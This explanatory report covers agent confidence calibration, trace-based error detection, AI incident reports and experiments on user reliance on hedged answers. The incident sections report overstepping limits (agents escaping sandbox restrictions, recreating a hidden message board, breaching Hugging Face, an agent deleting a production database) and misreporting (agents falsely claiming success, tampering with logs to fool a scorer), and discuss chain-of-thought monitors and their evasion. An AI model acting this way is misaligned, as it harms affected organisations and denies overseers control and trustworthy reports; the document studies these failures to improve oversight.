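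Across the 100 tasks, the instruction reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of faulty patches rated 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. The review cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23 because the agent took more steps.

Lower confidence improves the calibration of any overconfident agent, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the instruction lowered it more for bad patches than for good ones. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for both, 12 points for bad patches and 11 for good ones, so the instruction did little to help it tell them apart. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for bad patches and 5 for good ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Those differences would help a developer decide which patches to check, but with so few successes they could be due to chance.

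Reviewers may also do better when they can see more than the patch. Suvarna and colleagues had each model read 32 complete attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task, including error messages and test output, and choose the one most likely to have succeeded. On the easier benchmark, a random choice would succeed 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%. GLM-5.2's choices succeeded 65% of the time, and the small models' 54% to 55%. But choosing the best of many attempts is easier than judging a single one. On one task where only one of the 32 attempts had succeeded, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 as successes.

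### What a log of outcomes can correct

Platt scaling corrects an agent's stated confidence by fitting a curve to past estimates and outcomes. In one common form, it converts the stated confidence *c* to log-odds, adjusts them with two fitted numbers, *a* and *b*, and converts the result back to a probability:

corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* × ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)) + *b*))

If the log gave *a* = 0.4 and *b* = −1.1, a stated 90% would become 44% and a stated 60% would become 28%. As long as *a* is positive, the correction doesn't change the order of the tasks by estimate, so the AUROC stays the same.

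For GPT-5.2-Codex, Platt scaling, a simple correction based on past outcomes, cut the ECE of the standard reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. Reviews with the bug-finding instruction cost twice as much and had an ECE of 0.30. Platt scaling left the AUROC at 0.58.

The figure of 0.01 is probably too optimistic, though. Kaddour and colleagues mention no separate test tasks or cross-validation for this fit, and a curve fitted and scored on the same 100 tasks is almost certain to look well calibrated. The fitting procedure makes the average corrected estimate equal the actual success rate. Because GPT's estimates contained so little information, most of the corrected ones would also lie close to 35%, which leaves little room for error in any bin. If the researchers had fitted the curve on 50 tasks and tested it on the other 50, chance differences between the two halves would have produced an average gap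 of about 0.08, even if the agent's reliability never changed. That would still be a large improvement on 0.42.

Measured by Brier score, the estimates added little to the success rate alone. The last row gives the score each model would get by stating its overall success rate for every task, without judging the individual patch.

| Brier score (0 is best) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
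|---|---|---|---|
| Standard review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Review with a search for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Same success rate for every task | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The constant estimate does better for every model, but it has the advantage of using the actual success rate, which a developer would have to estimate from earlier work.

The correction can still change what she does. In the earlier example, she should check any patch with less than an 83% chance of being right. If she believed a stated 90%, she would skip the check. Once she corrects it to 44%, she knows she should check that patch and probably all the others. But she can't use the correction to decide which patches to check first.

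She also needs a separate correction for each model. On one command-line task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. But a model's correction may carry over between similar kinds of work. In that study, each model's overconfidence was nearly the same on both benchmarks, even though the small models succeeded far less often on the harder one.

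### Using signals from the whole run

To improve the ranking of tasks, a calibrator needs information beyond the agent's stated confidence. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, looked for it in the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, or piece of a word, as it writes. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, summarises these probabilities over a whole run with 48 features. Some describe how the model's certainty changes from step to step, and others how much it varies within a step. The rest cover the first and last steps and the run's overall structure, such as its length.

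A logistic model then gives each feature a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₄₈*x*₄₈ + *b*))

For example, a run with a total of 0.5 would get an estimate of 62%. If an unusually uncertain final step lowered the total by 1.2, the estimate would fall to 33%. The researchers chose this simple model because they had at most 500 labelled runs per benchmark, too few to train a large neural network reliably. Unlike the Platt result, their figures come from cross-validation: they repeatedly trained the calibrator on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows the version that keeps only the most useful features.

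| | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the first two benchmarks, the calibrator ranked answers noticeably better than the agent's own confidence did. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell sharply, mostly because the calibrator learned that the agent was usually wrong, which someone could also have learned from a log of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with temperature scaling, which can pull high estimates down towards 50% but not below it. That probably explains why temperature scaling left an ECE of about 0.43 on such a hard benchmark. Platt scaling doesn't have this limit and would have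 been a tougher comparison, but they didn't include it.

The ranking transferred to new tasks better than the percentages did. A calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, ranked answers to Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on that exam (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644). But its ECE was 0.504, because its percentages reflected the success rate on a much easier test. An operator might therefore use a calibrator trained elsewhere and correct its percentages with her own log. Rankings don't always transfer this well, though. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA ranked GPQA answers worse than one trained on GPQA.

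The researchers also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, whose questions need browsing and other tools. It had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared, at 0.118, but its AUROC was only 0.647, compared with 0.686 for a calibrator trained directly on GAIA.

Most of this evidence comes from question-answering tasks with older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The method also needs word probabilities, which the providers of most leading closed models don't release. It may add less to newer models. In tests by Li and colleagues, the models' stated confidence at the end of a run separated right answers from wrong ones better than the word-probability measures did, and classifiers that combined both did no better than stated confidence alone. Those classifiers used only five measures, so they didn't fully test the 48 features.

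### Rewarding accurate confidence during training

Another approach is to train the agent to state better estimates in the first place. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked agents to state at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. Once a run ended, its outcome became the correct answer for every step, and the agent earned a reward based on the Brier score:

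reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence, and *Y* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose the true chance of success is 30%. An agent that states 30% scores 0.79 on average, and one that states 90% scores 0.43. As with any proper scoring rule, the agent gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, in three simulated settings: household chores in ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. In the first experiments, the agent learned from recordings of earlier runs. The table gives the AUROC for individual steps, along with a control that predicted success from only the step number and output length.

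| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, with the effect of both removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

In two of the three settings, the control predicted success better than the trained agent. Failed runs tend to be longer, so a step late in a run is more likely to belong to a failure. An operator could get that warning by counting steps, without training the agent. But the final row suggests the agent also learned something else. The same adjustment left the untrained agent's confidence close to chance in all three settings. The WebShop result is the least certain because the test data contained only about 20 successful steps.

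Run length can also make a confidence measure look more informative than it is. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) predicted whether ALFWorld runs would succeed using a formula based on the product of GPT-5.1's confidence scores at each step. The formula achieved an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. It still achieved 0.92 to 0.94 when Matsnev replaced the scores with random numbers, because it was mostly measuring run length.

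### What the trained agent learned

Hathidara also trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, using four variants of the reward, each with an extra term to stop the confidence figures from bunching together. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents' Brier scores, 0.044 to 0.054, were no better than stating the overall success rate at every step would give.

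The first three steps are a better test, because the length of the run can't yet indicate whether the agent will fail. On those steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. An agent rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format reached 0.71. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The training didn't make the agent noticeably worse at its tasks.

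An agent's early estimate of whether it will succeed can be good because the agent recognises hard tasks or because it notices when a particular attempt is going badly. Hathidara separated these abilities by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, the training improved the agent's recognition of hard tasks but did not detectably improve its ability to tell good attempts from bad. In TextWorld, the trained agent got better at judging individual attempts in the first few steps, but a control experiment couldn't establish that the confidence reward was responsible.

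The agent's better recognition of hard tasks had limited practical value. If an operator had let it attempt only the half of the tasks in which it had the most early confidence, 36% would have succeeded without the training and 35% to 36% with it. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, showed a small gain in AUROC that could have been chance. Nobody has yet shown that the method helps a leading model, whose confidence may already be more informative.

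### Using doubt to ask a question

Sometimes an agent is likely to fail because the request is unclear. If a customer asks an agent to buy a shirt without giving a colour or size, more careful searching won't reveal what she wants. A single confidence figure can't distinguish an unclear request from a difficult task. Matsnev therefore had agents report both their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request at each step. The uncertainty score ranged from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one missing critical details. If it reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification.

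He tested five models on shopping and household tasks after removing details from half of the requests. A shopping request might lose its colour, and a household one might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the original version. Matsnev scored the agents by F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that were necessary) with recall (the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question):

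F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| F1 (1 is best) | Shopping, one figure | Shopping, two figures | Household, one figure | Household, two figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.125 | 0.151 | 0.367 | 0.638 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.116 | 0.614 | 0.771 | 0.722 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.405 | 0.756 | 0.087 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.074 | 0.505 | 0.433 | 0.639 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.165 | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.722 |

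The second figure improved the score in nine of the ten comparisons, but on the shopping tasks only GLM-4.7 would beat an agent that always asked a question. Such an agent would have a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.1 noticed about one in ten incomplete shopping requests, and nearly three-quarters of its questions were unnecessary. It did much better on the household tasks, where 94% of its questions were necessary and it caught almost half of the incomplete requests. A household request that doesn't say where to put the mug is more obviously incomplete than a shopping request that leaves out the colour of a shirt.

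The right threshold also depends on the model. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88, but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07 because GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking. An operator would have to use a log of earlier requests to choose the threshold, much as she would to correct a confidence figure.

Reporting the extra figure may also distract agents from the task. Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, success fell from 28.6% when agents reported one figure to 27.0% when they reported two, a difference that could be due to chance. Some individual drops were much larger. On a benchmark of simulated websites with no details removed, GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32% to 19%. Matsnev read runs that had failed only with the second figure and found that agents debated at length whether the request was complete, then gave little thought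 to what to do next.

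## Execution records and incident reports

Agents often misjudge their own work, but people and other programs can check what an agent did by reading its trace. A trace may show that an agent never paid a refund, even if the agent was confident it had. In tests from 2025, language models missed most of the errors in agents' traces. Later methods find many more, but they still perform poorly on long software tasks and unfamiliar systems. Finding evidence of a problem also doesn't always prevent harm. OpenAI staff had seen several warning signs before OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the first of them more than six weeks earlier.

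### One failed refund

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's agent to refund a $60 jacket she returned. The shop requires a supervisor's approval for refunds over $50, and the agent has a separate tool for requesting it.

| Step | What the trace contains | Technical error? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer asks for her $60 back | No |
| Plan | The agent writes that it will find the order and issue the refund | No |
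| First tool call | The agent looks up the order and gets back the price and the date of return | No |
| Second tool call | The agent calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount | No |
| Returned state | The tool replies "request accepted, status: awaiting approval" | No |
| Claim | The agent tells the customer that it has refunded her $60 | No |

The next day, a separate program looks up the order in the payments database. It finds that no money has left the shop's account and that no supervisor has received a request for approval. The run failed even though all of its software worked as designed.

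The agent made two mistakes. It never asked for approval, so the customer didn't get her money, and it then told her that she had. A developer fixing the agent needs to find the first mistake, while a supervisor deciding whether to believe its reports cares more about the second.

In this case, a careful reader could find both mistakes in the trace. If the tool had replied only "accepted", or if the bank had rejected the payment an hour later, the trace would not show that the customer was still waiting, and only the database check would reveal it. The check also has to be independent of the agent, because the agent may claim success after a failed run, as the agents in Advani's tests often did.

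### What monitoring tools capture

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. It divides a trace into spans, one for each operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. Each span has an identifier, a start and end time, a link to the operation that triggered it and a status that can mark an error. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the model, the tool and the amount of text processed, so one monitoring program can read traces from many agents.

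The conventions make it optional to record the messages themselves, which may contain personal data. Without the messages, a trace of the failed refund would list a few model calls and two tool calls, all successful. It wouldn't include the words "awaiting approval" or the agent's false claim.

Even a complete trace doesn't label most failures as errors. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected traces in a version of the OpenTelemetry format and had people mark the mistakes. In one span, a model provider rejects a call because the agent has made too many, and the status message includes the reason. In another, the agent writes that it will call a search agent, but its code only prints the task. The first mistake would trigger an ordinary software alert, but the second probably wouldn't, because printing text is a valid operation.

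Of the 841 mistakes in the collection, 42% were badly formatted output or failures to follow instructions. Technical failures, such as rejected calls, were rare, but the researchers warn that they can be catastrophic because agents often can't recover from them. The researchers provoked some of the mistakes by giving the coding agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, so the proportions may differ in ordinary work.

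### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in use. Providers and deployers of these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

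These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Coding agents and refund agents usually fall outside the high-risk category. For high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specify a log format or require an independent check of whether each task succeeded. A company could therefore keep logs for six months without finding out that some of its refunds never arrived.

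### Describing the ways agents fail

Someone has to describe failure modes before a program can search traces for them. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts read 150 traces from five multi-agent systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The result was MAST, a list of 14 failure modes in three groups.

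| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not noticing that the task is finished |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against the agent's own reasoning, not asking for clarification |
| Verification | 24% | Stopping too early, checking too little |

Several verification failures resembled the refund: in each, a shallow check passed but the task failed. One team of agents wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review but had bugs because the agents had not tested it against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check against each task's overall goal, that system's success rate improved by 15.6%.

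Three annotators applied the finished definitions with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers then gave the definitions and some examples to o1, an OpenAI model, which matched the human labels 94% of the time with a kappa of 0.77. From those two figures, agreement by chance works out to about 74%, which is high because most traces contain only a few of the 14 failure modes. The model found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was wrong.

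The human agreement of 0.88 comes from very few traces. The annotators labelled five traces in each of three rounds, and between rounds they discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. Agreement was 0.79 on two systems that were not used to write the definitions. The shares in the table are even less certain, because o1 labelled the 1,642 traces behind them.

A list of failure modes can also go out of date as designs change. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams in which each agent keeps its own memory, whereas the agents studied for MAST shared a workspace. Three of MAST's failure modes, including the most common one, repeated steps, don't arise in such teams. These teams have other failures instead, for example when an agent never discovers that another agent has the ability it needs.

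### Finding errors in a trace

Models tested on the TRAIL collection have a harder task than o1 had. They must find every error in a trace, mark the span where it occurred and choose its type from a list. The collection has 148 traces of agents that answered GAIA questions or fixed software bugs from SWE-bench, with an average of 5.7 errors per trace. People took almost two hours to label and check each trace. Reviewers went over 63 of the labelled traces and changed between 5% and 6% of the spans. But they could see the first annotator's labels, so two people labelling independently might have agreed less often.

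The main measure is joint accuracy, which counts an error as found only if the model correctly identifies both its location and its type. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the GAIA traces and 5% on the software traces. Length was part of the difficulty, as the software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and three of the eight models couldn't take in enough text to attempt them.

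*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) raised joint accuracy to 62% on the GAIA traces and 64% on the software traces by examining each span separately. Newer models that read a whole trace at once did no better than the models of 2025, which suggests that most of the improvement came from dividing up the trace rather than from using a newer model.

TRAIL is a poor test for false alarms, because 144 of its 148 traces contain at least one error. A program that flagged every trace would be right 97% of the time. Most of an agent's runs in real use may be fine, so a monitor also has to recognise when nothing went wrong.

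### Which step caused the failure

A developer with a failed run of 50 steps wants to know which step to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call this step the decisive error. They define it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the mistake at step *t* is decisive when

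*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

and no earlier step meets the same condition. In the refund example, the decisive error is the second tool call. If the agent had asked for approval at that point, the customer would have received her money. Correcting its final message would have made it honest but would not have paid her. A tool that finds only decisive errors would therefore help the developer to fix the agent, but it could miss the false claim that misled the customer.

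The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm designed most of these systems, and people designed one by hand. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion, so the final labels look more certain than the experts were. The best automated methods in 2025 identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%.

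*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports much better results with Claude Opus 5. The table compares them with the 2025 scores for each part of the dataset, as listed in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). It also includes the two sets of results for TRAIL.

| Test | What counts as correct | 2025 | 2026 |
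|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, GAIA questions | Place and type of error | 18% | 62% |
| TRAIL, software bugs | Place and type of error | 5% | 64% |
| Who&When, systems designed by algorithm | Exact step | 26% | 55% |
| Who&When, system designed by hand | Exact step | 9% | 29% |

On Who&When, a better model seems to have made a large difference. Opus 5 read each log one step at a time, a method the 2025 researchers had also tried, and correctly identified the decisive step in 42% of failures in the systems designed by algorithm and 26% in the one designed by hand. Judging by its percentages, the hand-designed part appears to contain only 58 failures, so the new method would have found 17 of the decisive steps and step-by-step reading 15.

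It remains difficult to find the step that caused a failure in long software tasks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found the critical error in 53% of failed customer-service runs on τ²-bench, but in only 24% of failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro, where runs averaged 120 steps.

### Guessing from position

Some methods may score well because errors tend to occur at predictable points in a run. *Structural Baselines Matter* argues that this is the main distortion in such tests and reports each score as a gain over guessing from position alone.

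*RecordRoute* (2026) tested a model that finds the step where an agent made an error. The model picked the exact step in 82% of cases on benchmarks that were not in its training data, but in only 49.0% of cases on unfamiliar agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools and to other agents). Always choosing the last step would have been right in 49.4% of those cases. The model still did better than a rival method on seven of the eight frameworks, but a developer with a new framework might learn as much by looking at the last step first.

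Better test data could make a step's position less useful for guessing where a run went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces Traverse, a set of long runs whose errors occur at varied points. People verified the first mistake in each failed run. Some runs contain no mistakes, so the set also tests for false alarms.

Researchers can also avoid doubtful labels by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) uses a dataset called Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. They know which step caused each failure because they put the error there. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and a method that finds them may do worse on an agent's own mistakes.

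### Blaming the wrong part

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faulty tests, missing permissions and broken software before blaming the agent for a failure. One way is to run the same agent in a different environment and see whether the failure recurs. If the refund agent had correctly tried to ask for approval but lacked permission to send the request, every agent in that shop would fail in the same way.

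Failures can also pass through several parts of a system. An agent may retrieve an outdated document and make a sensible plan from it, which a second agent then carries out faithfully. When it isn't obvious which part caused the failure, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the cause as unresolved instead of forcing a choice. The best of the four automated judges it discusses reached a kappa of 0.76 for agreement with human labels, and it cautions that combining several judges doesn't by itself make their verdicts reliable.

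Most of these tests begin with runs already known to have failed. A warning system has to find the failures first, and they may be rare. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 refunds and gets 50 wrong. A monitor that catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the good runs would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A supervisor who checked every alarm would find 40 of the 50 failures by reading 135 traces instead of all 1,000, but she might stop checking after two or three false alarms in a row.

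### How long failures went unnoticed

Incidents outside these tests show how long a failure can continue before anyone notices or reports it.

| Incident | Occurred | Noticed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's assistant deletes a production database | July 2025 | July 2025, by the user | July 2025, by the user |
| An AI agent accesses a Medicare portal | June 2026 | August 2026 | 10 September 2026, to the US government |
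| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | By Hugging Face, no later than 16 July; by OpenAI, 19–20 July | By Hugging Face, 16 July; by OpenAI, 21 July |

Jason Lemkin, a Replit user, was working with the assistant himself and soon noticed that his data was missing. He said the assistant also told him he couldn't restore the database, but an independent check showed that he could.

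The Medicare case took much longer to come to light. Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. At least a month passed before anyone learned that the agent had accessed the portal, and at least ten more days passed before the government received a report. The delay may be partly because nobody was waiting for a result from the portal the way Lemkin was waiting for his software.

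Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the breach of its systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by the time OpenAI came forward. The case supports the argument for giving agents identities that outsiders can check, although agents that use other people's credentials, as these did, might not present their own.

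### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability and were supposed to work separately, without open internet access. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier occasions when people or monitoring tools detected that something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of the board and of how much it mattered |
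| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity, and staff trace it to a hacking test | On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert follows an outage, and staff find that somebody has gained control of an internal server | Staff take the server offline and cancel the agents' credentials, and testing resumes on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff begin stopping the tests and link the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

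The first warning came about six weeks before the breach began on 11 July, the second about two weeks before, and the third six days before. The fourth came eight days after it began. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The company accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

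Staff treated the July warning mainly as a security problem with one server. They closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the agents' message board. By 8 July, the agents had created another board and regained access to the internet. The earlier records contained evidence that the agents were looking for ways around their restrictions, and repairing one server was unlikely to stop them.

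### Whether another monitor would have helped

OpenAI already had a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts, and alerts people to dangerous behaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI claims that the currently deployed version of the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

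The claim is plausible because the agents stated their intentions openly. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on. A program that read this sentence wouldn't have needed to infer much. But the claim is the company's own account of something that didn't happen, and there are several reasons to be cautious about it.

While investigating the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the claim is based on the improved monitor, the one that existed in July might have caught less. A fairer test would run the monitor exactly as it was before the incident on the logs from that week, mixed with logs from ordinary tests.

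Mixing in ordinary tests would also show how many false alarms the monitor raises. Agents in a hacking test spend their time planning attacks, so a monitor could easily flag thousands of harmless runs. An alarm on 9 or 10 July would have been much less useful if it had been one of 500 that day.

Someone would also have had to act on the alert. OpenAI had received three warnings by then, and testing was still under way. An alert that quoted the agents' reasoning would have been easier to understand than one about network activity, and it might have convinced staff to stop the tests. The late-May observation gives less reason for optimism, because a team had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the people who led the response in July didn't grasp what was happening.

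This kind of monitor also depends on models continuing to write down their real reasons. These agents did so to a remarkable degree, but later models might not.

### What outside investigators examined

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, checked part of OpenAI's account while working at its offices for a total of six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions from the report, except where they note otherwise.

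The investigators aimed to understand how the agents behaved. In the version published by Redwood Research, the period under investigation runs from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes both the late-May observation and the 19 July alert. Readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI for those two events and for the claim about the monitor.

Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and that they tried to tamper with logs to trick the program that scored the tests. Logs may therefore need protection from agents as well as their operators.

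According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further, with independent researchers establishing which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the behaviour came from a particular part of their training. The researchers would also assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a shorter one could establish the basic facts sooner.

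### What a few known incidents cannot show

The three incidents can't show how common such failures are without a count of similar runs that went well. They also can't show whether agents are becoming more dangerous. Two of them happened in the summer of 2026, but by then far more agents were in use, and journalists and investigators were paying closer attention.

The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because the table can include only failures that somebody has already noticed. If an agent gained access to a hospital's records in September 2026 and nobody finds out until the following spring, an October list would miss the case. The same is true of a failed refund if the customer never complains. Unnoticed failures could be much more common than deleted databases, and a company would find them only by checking a random sample of the runs its agents reported as successful.

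Published accounts also cover only some incidents. OpenAI released a detailed report after another company had made the breach public and called in the police. If an agent damages only its developer's systems, the developer can fix the problem without telling anyone, and a small company may not keep the traces needed to work out what happened. The best-documented incidents are therefore likely to come from large companies with extensive logs, and other organisations may take longer to notice similar failures.

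## Experiments on uncertainty and user reliance

A warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's tests continued after several warnings. Users face a smaller version of this problem whenever a chatbot or an agent says it isn't sure about its work. In experiments, some uncertainty cues led people to reject more wrong answers with little downside, while others made them doubt right and wrong answers alike. Clarifying questions also show that a system lacks information, but they made people check its work less.

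A good uncertainty cue leads users to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Whether a cue can do this depends partly on its source. Some researchers attach cues to answers at random, which isolates the effect of the wording but gives users no information about which answers are wrong. Cues based on a model's own confidence are only as informative as that confidence, which may predict errors well or hardly at all.

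### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 online workers in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to look up directly. Most participants also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had collected these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and chose four correct and four incorrect ones.

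In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The researchers picked at random which answers to hedge. A third group saw no hedges, and a fourth saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the web.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
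|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 67% | 52% | 60% | 35% |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Correct answers overall | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

First-person hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 percentage points without reducing acceptance of right ones. Overall accuracy, which the researchers had planned to test, rose from 64% to 73%, a statistically significant increase. The separate analysis of right and wrong answers was unplanned, so its results are more tentative. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

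Because the hedges were random, people couldn't have used them to tell which answers were wrong. They probably did better because the hedges prompted them to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

Hedging some answers may also have made people more willing to accept the others. The impersonal group accepted 83% of right answers with a hedge and 95% of those without one, while the group that saw no hedges accepted 89%. The loss on hedged answers and the gain on the others cancelled out. People who have seen some hedges may take the absence of one as a sign of confidence. A coding agent that flags a few of its patches as doubtful may therefore make a developer less careful with the rest.

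### How people read a hedge

Participants' explanations of the hedges suggest why the first-person wording had more effect. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the hedges to limitations of the system itself, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, which more often blamed conflicting information or the difficulty of the question. Looking elsewhere should help if the system is the problem, but it may seem pointless if the question is hard for everyone. A few participants thought the hedges were meant to avoid legal liability or make the system seem more human, which would give them no reason to check one answer more than another.

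*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. "I am sure it's" scored 84% and "I'm sure it's" scored 88%, probably a difference of one judgement. The gap between 4% and 52% is much too large to be explained by the small number of judgements.

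People don't take these phrases literally. "Not 100% sure" can mean 99% sure, but people relied on that phrase no more often than on a plain "I'm not sure". If a model used it for answers that were 95% likely to be right, people would rely on almost none of those answers, even though they should. The paper reports 336 instances of "not 100% sure" in chat models' output, along with 2,338 of "I'm not sure".

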